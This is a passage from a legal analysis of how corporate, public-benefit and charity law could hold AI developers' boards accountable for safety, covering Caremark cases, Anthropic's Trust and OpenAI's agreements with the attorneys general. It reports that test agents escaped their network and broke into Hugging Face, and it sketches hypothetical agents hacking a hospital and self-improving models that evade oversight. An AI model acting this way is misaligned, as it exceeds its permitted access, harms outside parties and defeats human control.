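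By April 2026 the court had approved the settlement, which gave Meta $190 million, less than 4% of the fine. Insurers paid, so it gave the directors little personal reason to behave differently. The other terms could matter more for safety. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Meta agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors. At an AI developer, comparable terms would help safety staff warn the board.

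### Officers who keep warnings from the board

Warnings about AI models tend not to reach directors, so it matters whether executives also have a duty of oversight. The Court of Chancery held in 2023 that they do, in a case about David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's during a period of widespread complaints about sexual misconduct. Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas and must report red flags upward. The court later dismissed the claims against the company's directors, according to ACC Docket's *Board Oversight Duties*.

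The executive in charge of AI research therefore has an oversight duty for that research. A chief technology officer who learns that test agents have reached the internet and deliberately keeps this from the board would be in a worse legal position than directors who never heard of it. The duty probably does not cover the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June, since on-call staff are not usually corporate officers.

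A shareholder who wants to sue an officer must still overcome the board's authority to decide whether the company sues. The first Boeing plaintiffs lost their claim against the company's officers because they had not shown that the directors were incapable of bringing it themselves.

### Why business risk is not enough

Allen wanted boards to monitor the business as well as its compliance with the law, but later judges have enforced only the duty to monitor compliance. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly ignored signs of trouble in the subprime mortgage market before the bank lost billions there. The court thought it "almost impossible" to determine in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a business risk properly, and it did not want to discourage them from taking risks.

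The 2022 SolarWinds decision is closer to AI. Hackers had broken into the software company's update system and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The court treated cybersecurity as mission critical for such a company but dismissed the suit. It held that how much to spend on keeping criminals out is a business decision when no statute or regulation sets a standard. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

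The SolarWinds judge said that one could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable over business risk alone. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI might provide such a case, because some of its risks are extreme. An AI developer is also in a different position from SolarWinds if its own agents carry out the attack. But the size of a danger is weak evidence of the directors' state of mind. A board that sincerely believes a catastrophe is very unlikely may be badly wrong without acting in bad faith.

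Bubb and Cohen (2026) explain in *Splitting Caremark's Atom* why illegality has become, in practice, a precondition for an oversight claim. Bad faith means consciously disregarding a known obligation. A statute creates such an obligation, but directors are generally free to choose among lawful strategies, including very risky ones. On this account, even the inattention of Silicon Valley Bank's board before the bank collapsed could not in practice support an oversight claim. Courts also ask whether the neglected legal risk was central to the business, because neglecting something so important suggests that the directors did not care. A company that sells only frontier AI models could hardly deny that their safety is central, so a plaintiff's main difficulty would be finding a law the company had broken.

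Some scholars read the cases more generously. *Mission Critical ESG* argues that the test is whether a risk is critical to the company's success, not whether it is a legal risk. That is a reasonable reading of *Marchand*, but it is hard to reconcile with the SolarWinds decision, and harder still after the second Boeing case.

### A near miss at Boeing

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737-9 at 15,000 feet. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and never put them back.

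The accident was expensive for the company even though it caused little physical harm. The aviation regulator alleged 97 instances of noncompliance and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had violated an agreement it made after the earlier crashes, and a new agreement required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the crash victims' families. Shareholders sued again, but in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case because they had not adequately alleged bad faith.

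By then Boeing had put the reforms from its earlier settlement into effect. The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders used the resulting reports to compile 95 pages of what they called red flags. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Under the decision, a warning counts only if it reached the directors and made the need to act obvious. It must also point to illegality or approaching disaster, and the misconduct it suggests must resemble what later caused the harm.

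The decision sets a high bar for bad faith even when directors know about legal problems. Directors had received reports that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not think this required the board to step in, because management was working on the problem. A board can apparently satisfy its duty by listening to reports and letting management keep trying, even if management keeps failing.

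In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden consider the court's approach to liability narrower than that of other recent rulings. They list the minor injuries among the facts that distinguish the case, which suggests that a plaintiff may have a weaker claim after a near miss than after an accident that kills many people, even if the directors behaved identically. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley recommend detailed records of the board's attention to safety as a defence. They represented Boeing, but the outcome supports their advice. An AI developer that followed it would hold regular safety briefings for its board, which are useful in themselves but also protect directors who do little with them.

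### How a safety statute changes the claim

Directors may take risks with the company's money, but they may not knowingly break the law to increase its profits. The leading case is *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which followed an explosion that killed 29 coal miners. Shareholders alleged that the company's dominant chief executive had deliberately broken mine safety rules to cut costs. The court held that directors cannot be loyal to a corporation while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". This applies however profitable the violation is, so a board may not choose to break the law because a fine would cost less than complying. The Massey shareholders never benefited from this principle, because another company acquired Massey and the court dismissed their suit in 2017.

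Combined with AI safety statutes, this principle could turn some catastrophic risks from business risks into legal ones. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A board that knows the company is ignoring its plan is now tolerating a violation of law, whereas ignoring the danger before such a law existed was a business judgment, however poor.

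*The Ungovernable Machine* applies the argument to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system with limited human review changes the mechanisms by which it improves itself, so that each version is better at making the next. The essay argues that if a company's main products depend on such a system, the ability to control it is plausibly mission critical. Companies lose that ability partly through their own choices, such as switching off tamper-proof logs to gain speed or letting a model deploy its own code changes. These choices save money, and a plaintiff could cite them as evidence that the failure was deliberate. The essay adds that for developers covered by SB 53, control of such systems is also a matter of legal compliance, because the plan the law requires must deal with models that evade internal oversight.

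Stanford Law School's essay acknowledges that no court has yet held self-improving AI to be mission critical. It would treat a company's failure to file a report under SB 53 as one fact among several, not as proof that the directors acted in bad faith. In the essay's view, a board governs badly if it ignores the statute or if its lawyers never mention it, but it may have acted in bad faith only if it knew about the statute.

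That argument is persuasive for knowing violations, but many dangerous decisions don't involve any. A developer could follow its plan exactly, which is easy if the plan is vague, and still run a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster.

A recent banking case shows what a knowing violation can look like. After Regions Bank paid $191 million over illegal overdraft fees, a shareholder sued to recover the money. The directors had allegedly taken a year and a half to end the fees so that the bank could plan how to replace the lost revenue. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let the ignored-warnings claim proceed in September 2025, as Weinstein, Richter and Ranga report in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. An AI company's board that learned of an unlawful testing practice and put off fixing it until after a product launch would be in much the same position.

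Regions, however, had already paid its $191 million. If no regulator punishes an AI developer's violation, the company may have only profited from it, leaving no damages to recover. Bubb and Cohen would stop directors from offsetting the company's enforcement losses with its illegal profits, but even under their measure, damages are zero until somebody enforces the law. Until then, a shareholder's best request would be an injunction against a continuing violation. The judge could find that the directors were breaching their duty without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but the shareholder would still have to show that the company faced irreparable harm.

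### Has oversight liability grown too large?

Some critics would restrict these claims rather than extend them to AI. Ebrahim (2025), in *Against Corporate Oversight*, argues that courts have applied the oversight duty "too expansively and inconsistently". He writes mainly about cybersecurity, where he thinks fear of liability makes directors too cautious without making companies much safer. He wants courts to return to the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith and with some rational basis. One of his proposals is to treat oversight as a duty of care, which would let the usual charter clause protect directors from damages.

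The number of suits lends this some support. Shapira (2025) observes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that an oversight suit now follows "virtually every corporate fiasco". In December 2025 Vice Chancellor Lori Will warned of "doctrinal sprawl" when she dismissed a claim over a director's sexual harassment of employees, partly because employment law already provided a remedy. Weeks later McCormick declined to follow her in a case about sexual assaults by agents of eXp Realty, an estate agency. Will's decision is on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. If her reasoning prevails, AI companies could argue that outsiders harmed by their models already have other remedies and that fiduciary law should not apply.

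However, *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025), a study of every Delaware oversight decision since 1996, found that courts rarely impose liability, although the doctrine has changed how boards work. Shiman argues that the doctrine's reputation has outgrown its effects. Bubb and Cohen go further, claiming that shareholders are worse off than before *Caremark*, when they could at least challenge an inattentive board for gross negligence. For business risks, they write, plaintiffs now face a "super bad faith" threshold.

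The doctrine hardly seems to impose excessive liability, since it took 29 years to produce its first trial of this kind, which ended after a day at the insurers' expense. Directors may still be timid, as Ebrahim worries, because people can fear liability even when it is remote. But whether their extra caution is wasteful depends on what it prevents. A bank that delays a new app to check its passwords may lose more than it gains, whereas a month's delay is worthwhile if it avoids even a modest chance of mass death.

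### One board, two near misses

A hypothetical company can show how these rules would work together. It is a Delaware corporation that trains frontier models in California and tests how well its AI agents can hack. It has the usual charter clause and nine directors, none of whom stands to gain personally from unsafe tests.

At first, nothing has gone wrong. A researcher has warned the chief technology officer in writing that the test network is not properly isolated from the internet. The board has no safety committee, and the tests do not appear in two years of its minutes. A shareholder could plead a no-system claim modelled on *Marchand*, arguing that control of the agents is mission critical and that the directors set up no way to be informed about it.

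The claim would almost certainly fail. The company has lost nothing, and unless it has broken a law, the judge would regard the tests as a business risk. Even a superficial annual safety briefing might show that the board had some reporting system. The researcher's warning would not help, because no director saw it. The claim would be stronger if the minutes recorded that at least five directors knew the tests violated a safety statute and voted to continue them for commercial reasons. The shareholder could then rely on *Massey* and ask for an injunction.

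Now suppose that the agents escape and break into a hospital's computers without hurting any patients. The company loses $20 million in clean-up costs and penalties, which gives shareholders a credible basis for demanding its records. If those records confirm that the board had no way of learning about the tests, the no-system claim becomes serious. Evidence that the directors regularly received safety reports would probably defeat the claim, even if the reports were poor.

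A claim that the board ignored warnings would still fail at this stage, because the warning went no further than the chief technology officer. That officer may have breached a duty, but the board would normally decide whether to sue. Damages could not exceed the $20 million, whatever might have happened to the patients. More importantly, the directors now know about the danger.

Eight months later the agents escape through the same connection, and this time the company loses $200 million. The minutes show that sealing the network would have delayed a product by two months and that the directors decided to wait. This is probably the strongest case a shareholder will get, because the earlier escape was an unmistakable warning of the same failure and the board put revenue ahead of the repair, as the Regions directors allegedly did. If a statute required the network to be secure, *Massey* would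 apply too.

Suppose instead that after the first escape the board had set up a safety committee, hired an outside firm and asked for monthly reports, and that the agents then escaped again through a flaw nobody had noticed. The shareholder would probably lose. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the theory that a new failure after promised reforms should bring stiffer liability, which Boeing's shareholders argued without success. An intermediate case would be harder, where the monthly reports repeatedly showed that the original repair was behind schedule. Zurn's treatment of the false certifications suggests that directors could avoid liability even then, provided they believed that management was making a genuine effort.

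If a third escape caused a catastrophe and bankrupted the company, an administrator could sue the directors, as Teligent's did. But the administrator could collect no more than the directors' own wealth and their insurance, which would cover only a tiny part of the damage.

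## Who can enforce an AI company's safety mission?

That hypothetical company was an ordinary corporation, so its directors had to worry about outsiders mainly because harming them could cost the company money. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Each has also given a separate body power over choosing directors, so that someone other than investors can protect the mission. This body is a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI.

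The law gives very few people the right to enforce a company's mission. That right could avoid the loss requirement that defeats most derivative suits, because a company can neglect its mission without losing money.

### The duty to balance

The duty comes from Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute. In the earlier example of a risky training method, an ordinary board could focus on the $300 million the method added to annual profit, but a PBC's board must also consider the expected cost of $1 billion a year to everybody else.

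Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* assigns no weights to the competing interests, so it is less clear how heavily a board must weigh the danger to outsiders. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied a serious assessment of the danger, had no conflict of interest and went ahead anyway would be very hard to challenge, while one that never asked about the danger would be easier to challenge because its decision was not informed. In practice, the duty mostly requires directors to find out how a decision affects outsiders before they make it.

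The people an AI company's safety mission is meant to protect cannot enforce it themselves. Under Section 365(b), the public benefit corporation form gives directors no duty to people who have an interest in the public benefit or whom the company's conduct affects. The board must balance the interests of someone who would die in an AI disaster, but that person has no claim if the board fails to do so.

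Even a shareholder who proves a breach will seldom recover money from the directors. Unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the usual charter clause protects directors from damages. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict, which matters at AI companies, where a director's shares may be worth billions of dollars.

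The remaining remedy is a court order, which is probably what somebody worried about a future catastrophe would want. The statute does not require a loss to the company for there to be a breach, but it leaves open whose irreparable harm would justify an injunction. A judge could reasonably count harm to the people whose interests the directors had to balance, but no court appears to have decided the point in an AI case.

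At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the facts about how well the company has done. The company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require this.

### How many shares a plaintiff needs

Section 367 restricts who can sue over the balancing duty. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares when they file. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they must own at least 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

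Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, so a shareholder below the ownership minimum could argue for a right to sue personally. A 2020 amendment extended the minimum to every kind of action that enforces the balancing duty. The minimum does not apply to other fiduciary claims, so someone with a single share in a PBC can still try to bring an oversight claim.

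The 2% minimum is very high for a large private AI company. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and 2% of that is $19.3 billion. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two per cent of that is $30 billion, so the lower $2 million alternative applies.

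OpenAI was still private when it restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit's 26% stake was then worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

| Company | Valuation | 2% of valuation | Minimum holding to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private (May 2026) | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed (November 2026) | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
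| OpenAI, private (October 2025) | $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The figures for private companies are approximate, because the statute counts shares and different classes of share can have different values.

Going public therefore cut the minimum for Anthropic by a factor of nearly 10,000. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives an offering price of $83 and an opening price of $111.50. Plaintiffs would together have needed 24,097 shares at the offering price or 17,938 at the opening price. A pension fund, a university endowment or a few dozen well-paid employees could reach that number, whereas only the largest investors could have met the old requirement. Plaintiffs would still have to meet the ordinary rules for derivative suits and find lawyers willing to take a case that is unlikely to produce damages.

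OpenAI has taken only the first steps towards a listing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an offering by June 2026, at a reported value of up to $1 trillion. In October, critics still said the company was heading for an offering. Until its shares are listed, a shareholder needs the full 2% to sue. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns far more than that, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the PBC's board and would have to approve a suit over their own decisions.

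### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders did not expect the public benefit corporation form to be enough. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have both the accountability and the incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The trust it created has five seats for experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. These trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

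The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It holds this power through a special class of stock, Class T, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering. Class T carries no right to dividends or other money, and generally no vote on other matters. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

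The trustees can therefore replace directors who neglect safety without proving anything to a judge. Suing those directors over the balancing duty would be harder. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports that the Trust held one Class T share in early October 2026. One share is far less than 2% of the company, and it seems unlikely to be worth $2 million, since it does not trade and pays nothing.

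Trustees might neglect their own duties, for example by choosing passive directors or leaving seats empty. The Trust had four of the seven board seats before the offering, but loops found that one of the four was still vacant in October, after a resignation in May. The vacancy temporarily left the Trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats, which was no longer a majority, and the chief executive could generally break a tie. This is weak evidence of neglect, since a good director may take months to find.

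Only insiders appear to have the right to take the trustees to court. In a 2023 description of the Trust's design, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, lawyers said that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The description mentions no such right for members of the public. The company is an awkward enforcer because the trustees' job is to oversee it. Shareholders would be more likely to complain that the trustees cared too much about safety than too little.

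Shareholders can also overrule the Trust. Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could end it and remove the directors it had appointed. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take control after that. He also considers the Trust competent at governance but not devoted to AI safety.

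If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust currently depends on the goodwill of the people it supervises. The founders may well care more about safety than the average investor, but they also run the business, and oversight is most useful when the people running a business have persuaded themselves that a risk is acceptable.

### Can mission guardians backfire?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that mission guardians with the power to override investors can harm both investors and the mission. They count only three companies that have ever given guardians this power: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (described in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

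When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

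OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and the directors who had been most concerned about safety lost their seats. Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

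Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because investors could dismiss the guardians. He thinks guardians who fear dismissal will push the company somewhat towards safety without provoking a revolt. He is less confident about the OpenAI Foundation, which investors cannot remove, though he doubts that its current directors will do anything drastic.

Three companies provide little evidence. Unilever's value also fell for other reasons, including an unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business, and its dispute over where to sell ice cream is a poor guide to decisions about mass death. The OpenAI episode is more relevant because it shows that the legal power to dismiss an executive achieves little if the staff will follow that executive elsewhere. But the directors had given employees almost no explanation, so guardians who published specific evidence of danger might do better.

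Letting investors dismiss guardians also has a drawback that Fried underrates. Investors will most want to dismiss them when safety costs the most, for example when the guardians want to hold back a model worth $50 billion in sales. Guardians who can win only concessions that cost investors little may get a better test or a month's delay. Those are useful, and a month may sometimes be enough, but they would not stop a company determined to take a catastrophic risk.

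The best argument for guardians is that nobody else inside a public benefit corporation has both the power and a reason to act for outsiders. The people at risk cannot sue, shareholders gain from risks that fall on others, and directors who weigh the danger badly owe no damages. Guardians can also act on a chance of disaster too small to persuade a judge. A weak guardian therefore seems better than none, provided regulators do not treat it as a substitute for their own supervision.

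### Why charity law does not require a loss

The body that protects OpenAI's mission is a charity, unlike Anthropic's. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their fiduciary duties to its mission. The people it serves are usually too numerous and hard to identify to sue on its behalf, so the law gives that task to the state attorney general.

The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority, because California law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

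An attorney general enforcing a charity's purpose does not need to show that anyone lost money. The wrong is using the charity's assets or powers for something other than its mission. A court can order the directors to change course, remove them or make them return what they took. If the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit allowed a dangerous release because a delay would hurt the share price, they would breach their duty when they made that decision, even if the model never harmed anyone.

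This power suits catastrophic risk much better than a shareholder's claim does, but it has limits. Courts give a charity's directors considerable freedom over honest judgments, so the state would need evidence that they were disloyal or seriously careless. Attorneys general have small charity departments, other priorities and elections to win. The power also applies only where a charity is involved, so it would not help against Google or Meta, which no charity controls.

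### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The two attorneys general used this authority when OpenAI wanted to restructure. In December 2024 the company proposed to let a PBC run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced similar conditions the next day.

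The most important condition replaces the balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. In the training example, an OpenAI board could not weigh the $300 million of extra profit against the danger. It could still argue that the method served the mission, perhaps by speeding up medical research, so the rule does not force the board to choose the safest option.

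The rule is part of the PBC's charter as well as the agreement. A shareholder could therefore argue that breaking it violates the charter and is not only a failure to balance interests, so neither the 2% minimum nor the directors' special protection applies. OpenAI would answer that this is still a balancing claim. No court has ruled on the question.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own release standards. Its chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

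The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The agents escaped during an internal test, before any release. The committee's authority over development probably allowed it to stop such a test, but it could use that authority only if it knew something was wrong. The chair's right to information depends largely on what the PBC's board is told. If the alert of 27 June reached only the on-call staff, the agreement would not have required anyone to tell the committee.

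Other conditions keep the attorneys general informed. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. It also pays for the experts California hires to review such plans.

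OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state could ask a judge to make OpenAI keep its promises. Neither side can end the agreement alone. California also reserved all its other rights, so it can still sue under charity law or other laws. The agreement gives members of the public no right to enforce it, so they would probably have to persuade one of the attorneys general to act.

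The campaign Not For Private Gain, which includes some of the agreement's sharpest critics, called it a substantial improvement on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The signatories include a former OpenAI employee and two members of LASST, the nonprofit that later sued over the break-in. They thought the attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They wanted the committee to record its reasons when it made each major decision, which would give the state something to examine.

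They worried most about divided loyalty. All but one of the nonprofit's directors then sat on the PBC's board too, where they owed duties to investors on most matters other than safety. The agreement requires annual training on how to keep the two roles apart, but this seems a weak safeguard. Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit will receive additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could make it favour speed over caution.

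### The first year

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year assessment published by a group of critics in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, now serve only on its board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. Two finance executives who became directors in July sit on both boards.

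The critics suggest that Christiano's appointment was partly public relations, because it followed the outcry over Hugging Face. The timing supports this view, but the choice of Christiano does not, because he has warned publicly about AI takeover and is the kind of independent director with relevant expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for a year earlier.

The *OpenAI Report Card* makes a stronger case about conflicts of interest. It reports that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. These shareholdings matter legally because the special protection for PBC directors covers only disinterested decisions. A director with a stake in a supplier might lose that protection if, for example, a decision to keep training at full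 speed also meant larger orders for the supplier. The shareholdings do not prove, however, that the contract was bad for OpenAI.

The critics' claims about safety are less careful. They say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by their own account the closures took place over about two years, and OpenAI disbanded two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. They also say that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff and fund its safety committee properly. The closest provision in the California agreement requires the PBC to supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. It is still fair to ask whether a few part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees, and the break-in gives the attorneys general good reason to do so.

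OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, which critics see as a retreat. Fried thinks the change matters little because the attorneys general still require the nonprofit to focus on safety. He seems right about the legal effect, since the mission-only rule applies to safety and security issues whatever the mission statement says. But he also told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made a share offering difficult, and the missing word would matter more if they agreed.

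Delaware has since begun to use its powers. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information without accusing it of anything. The state can use it to demand internal messages that a shareholder would struggle to get, including any that show whether the safety committee heard about the warnings in May and June. Delaware does not appear to have announced any findings or filed a lawsuit since then, but California sued OpenAI two weeks after Baker's report.

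### Musk v. OpenAI

A donor, Elon Musk, started the longest court fight over OpenAI's mission. He helped found the nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars, then left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for the public, and that the defendants had broken it by building a business for private gain. He also claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves, and accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, of helping them.

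A donor usually has no special right to police a charity after making a gift, unless the terms of the gift reserve one. Musk was also an unusual representative of the public, because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI accuses him of "improper and anti-competitive behavior" and of trying to seize control of the nonprofit for personal gain (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). Even if the accusation is false, a rival who wins such a case may benefit from slowing a competitor down, an interest that an attorney general doesn't have.

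Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury ruled against him because he had sued too late. The time limit for a claim like his starts when the plaintiff knows, or should know, about the wrong, and OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019.

The verdict did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, or how far a donor may challenge a restructuring that two attorneys general have accepted. Musk said he would appeal, and a court may eventually have to decide these questions if he succeeds. Even if he fails, the attorneys general can use the trial's evidence about directors' outside investments, as the critics did in their assessment.

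Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company drifts from its mission gradually. Each step may look too small to justify suing, and by the time the danger is obvious, the early steps may be too old to challenge. Attorneys general have more time to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim about OpenAI's decisions in 2019 could remain possible until 2029. The state might have trouble explaining why it let OpenAI restructure in 2025, but it agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete.

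## Can people exposed to a risk sue before they are hurt?

A donor or shareholder who sues an AI company complains about a broken promise or harm to the company. Someone who might die in an AI catastrophe has a more direct complaint, because their own life is at risk. But they have not been hurt yet, and American courts are much more willing to consider an order to prevent harm than to award money for harm that may never happen.

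Suppose a nurse in Oakland sues a San Francisco frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The developer tests how well its AI agents can hack, and in an earlier test they escaped and broke into another company's computers. The nurse has lost nothing and has never used the developer's products, but wants the tests to stop until an outside firm has checked that the agents cannot reach the internet.

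### Standing in federal court

A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete, personal injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The strictest rule for future injuries comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because they often spoke to people whom the government might target. The Supreme Court required an injury that was "certainly impending". It rejected the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs would be harmed only if five things happened, including the government choosing their contacts as targets and the interception succeeding. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and later decisions use both phrases.

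The nurse's case depends on a similar chain of events. The agents must escape again, they must attack something the nurse relies on, such as the hospital's computers, and the attack must hurt the nurse. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance, the whole chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The earlier escape makes only the first step more likely.

People cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. The Court held this in *Clapper*, where some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. Under the federal rules, that would make it harder for LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, to establish standing, although LASST says it spent its money responding to a break-in that had already happened.

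In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that whether people can sue over a risk depends on the remedy they seek. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people recover damages. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone during the period covered by the case. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and cannot recover damages because she arrives unhurt. But it said that someone exposed to a risk may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

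Lower courts have sometimes accepted a small risk as grounds to sue. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the government's exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that the exemptions would give about one person in 200,000 skin cancer over a lifetime. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would be expected to become ill. The federal appeals court in Washington considered this enough for standing, the right to bring the case, but the group lost on other grounds.

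By that measure the nurse has a good case. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill one Californian in 100, the nurse's chance of dying in it is 1 in 100,000 a year. This is twice the ozone risk, which was spread over a lifetime and was mostly a risk of curable cancer. But the evidence for the AI risk is weaker, because scientists had measured how ultraviolet light affects skin cancer rates, whereas any figure for an AI catastrophe is largely a matter of judgment.

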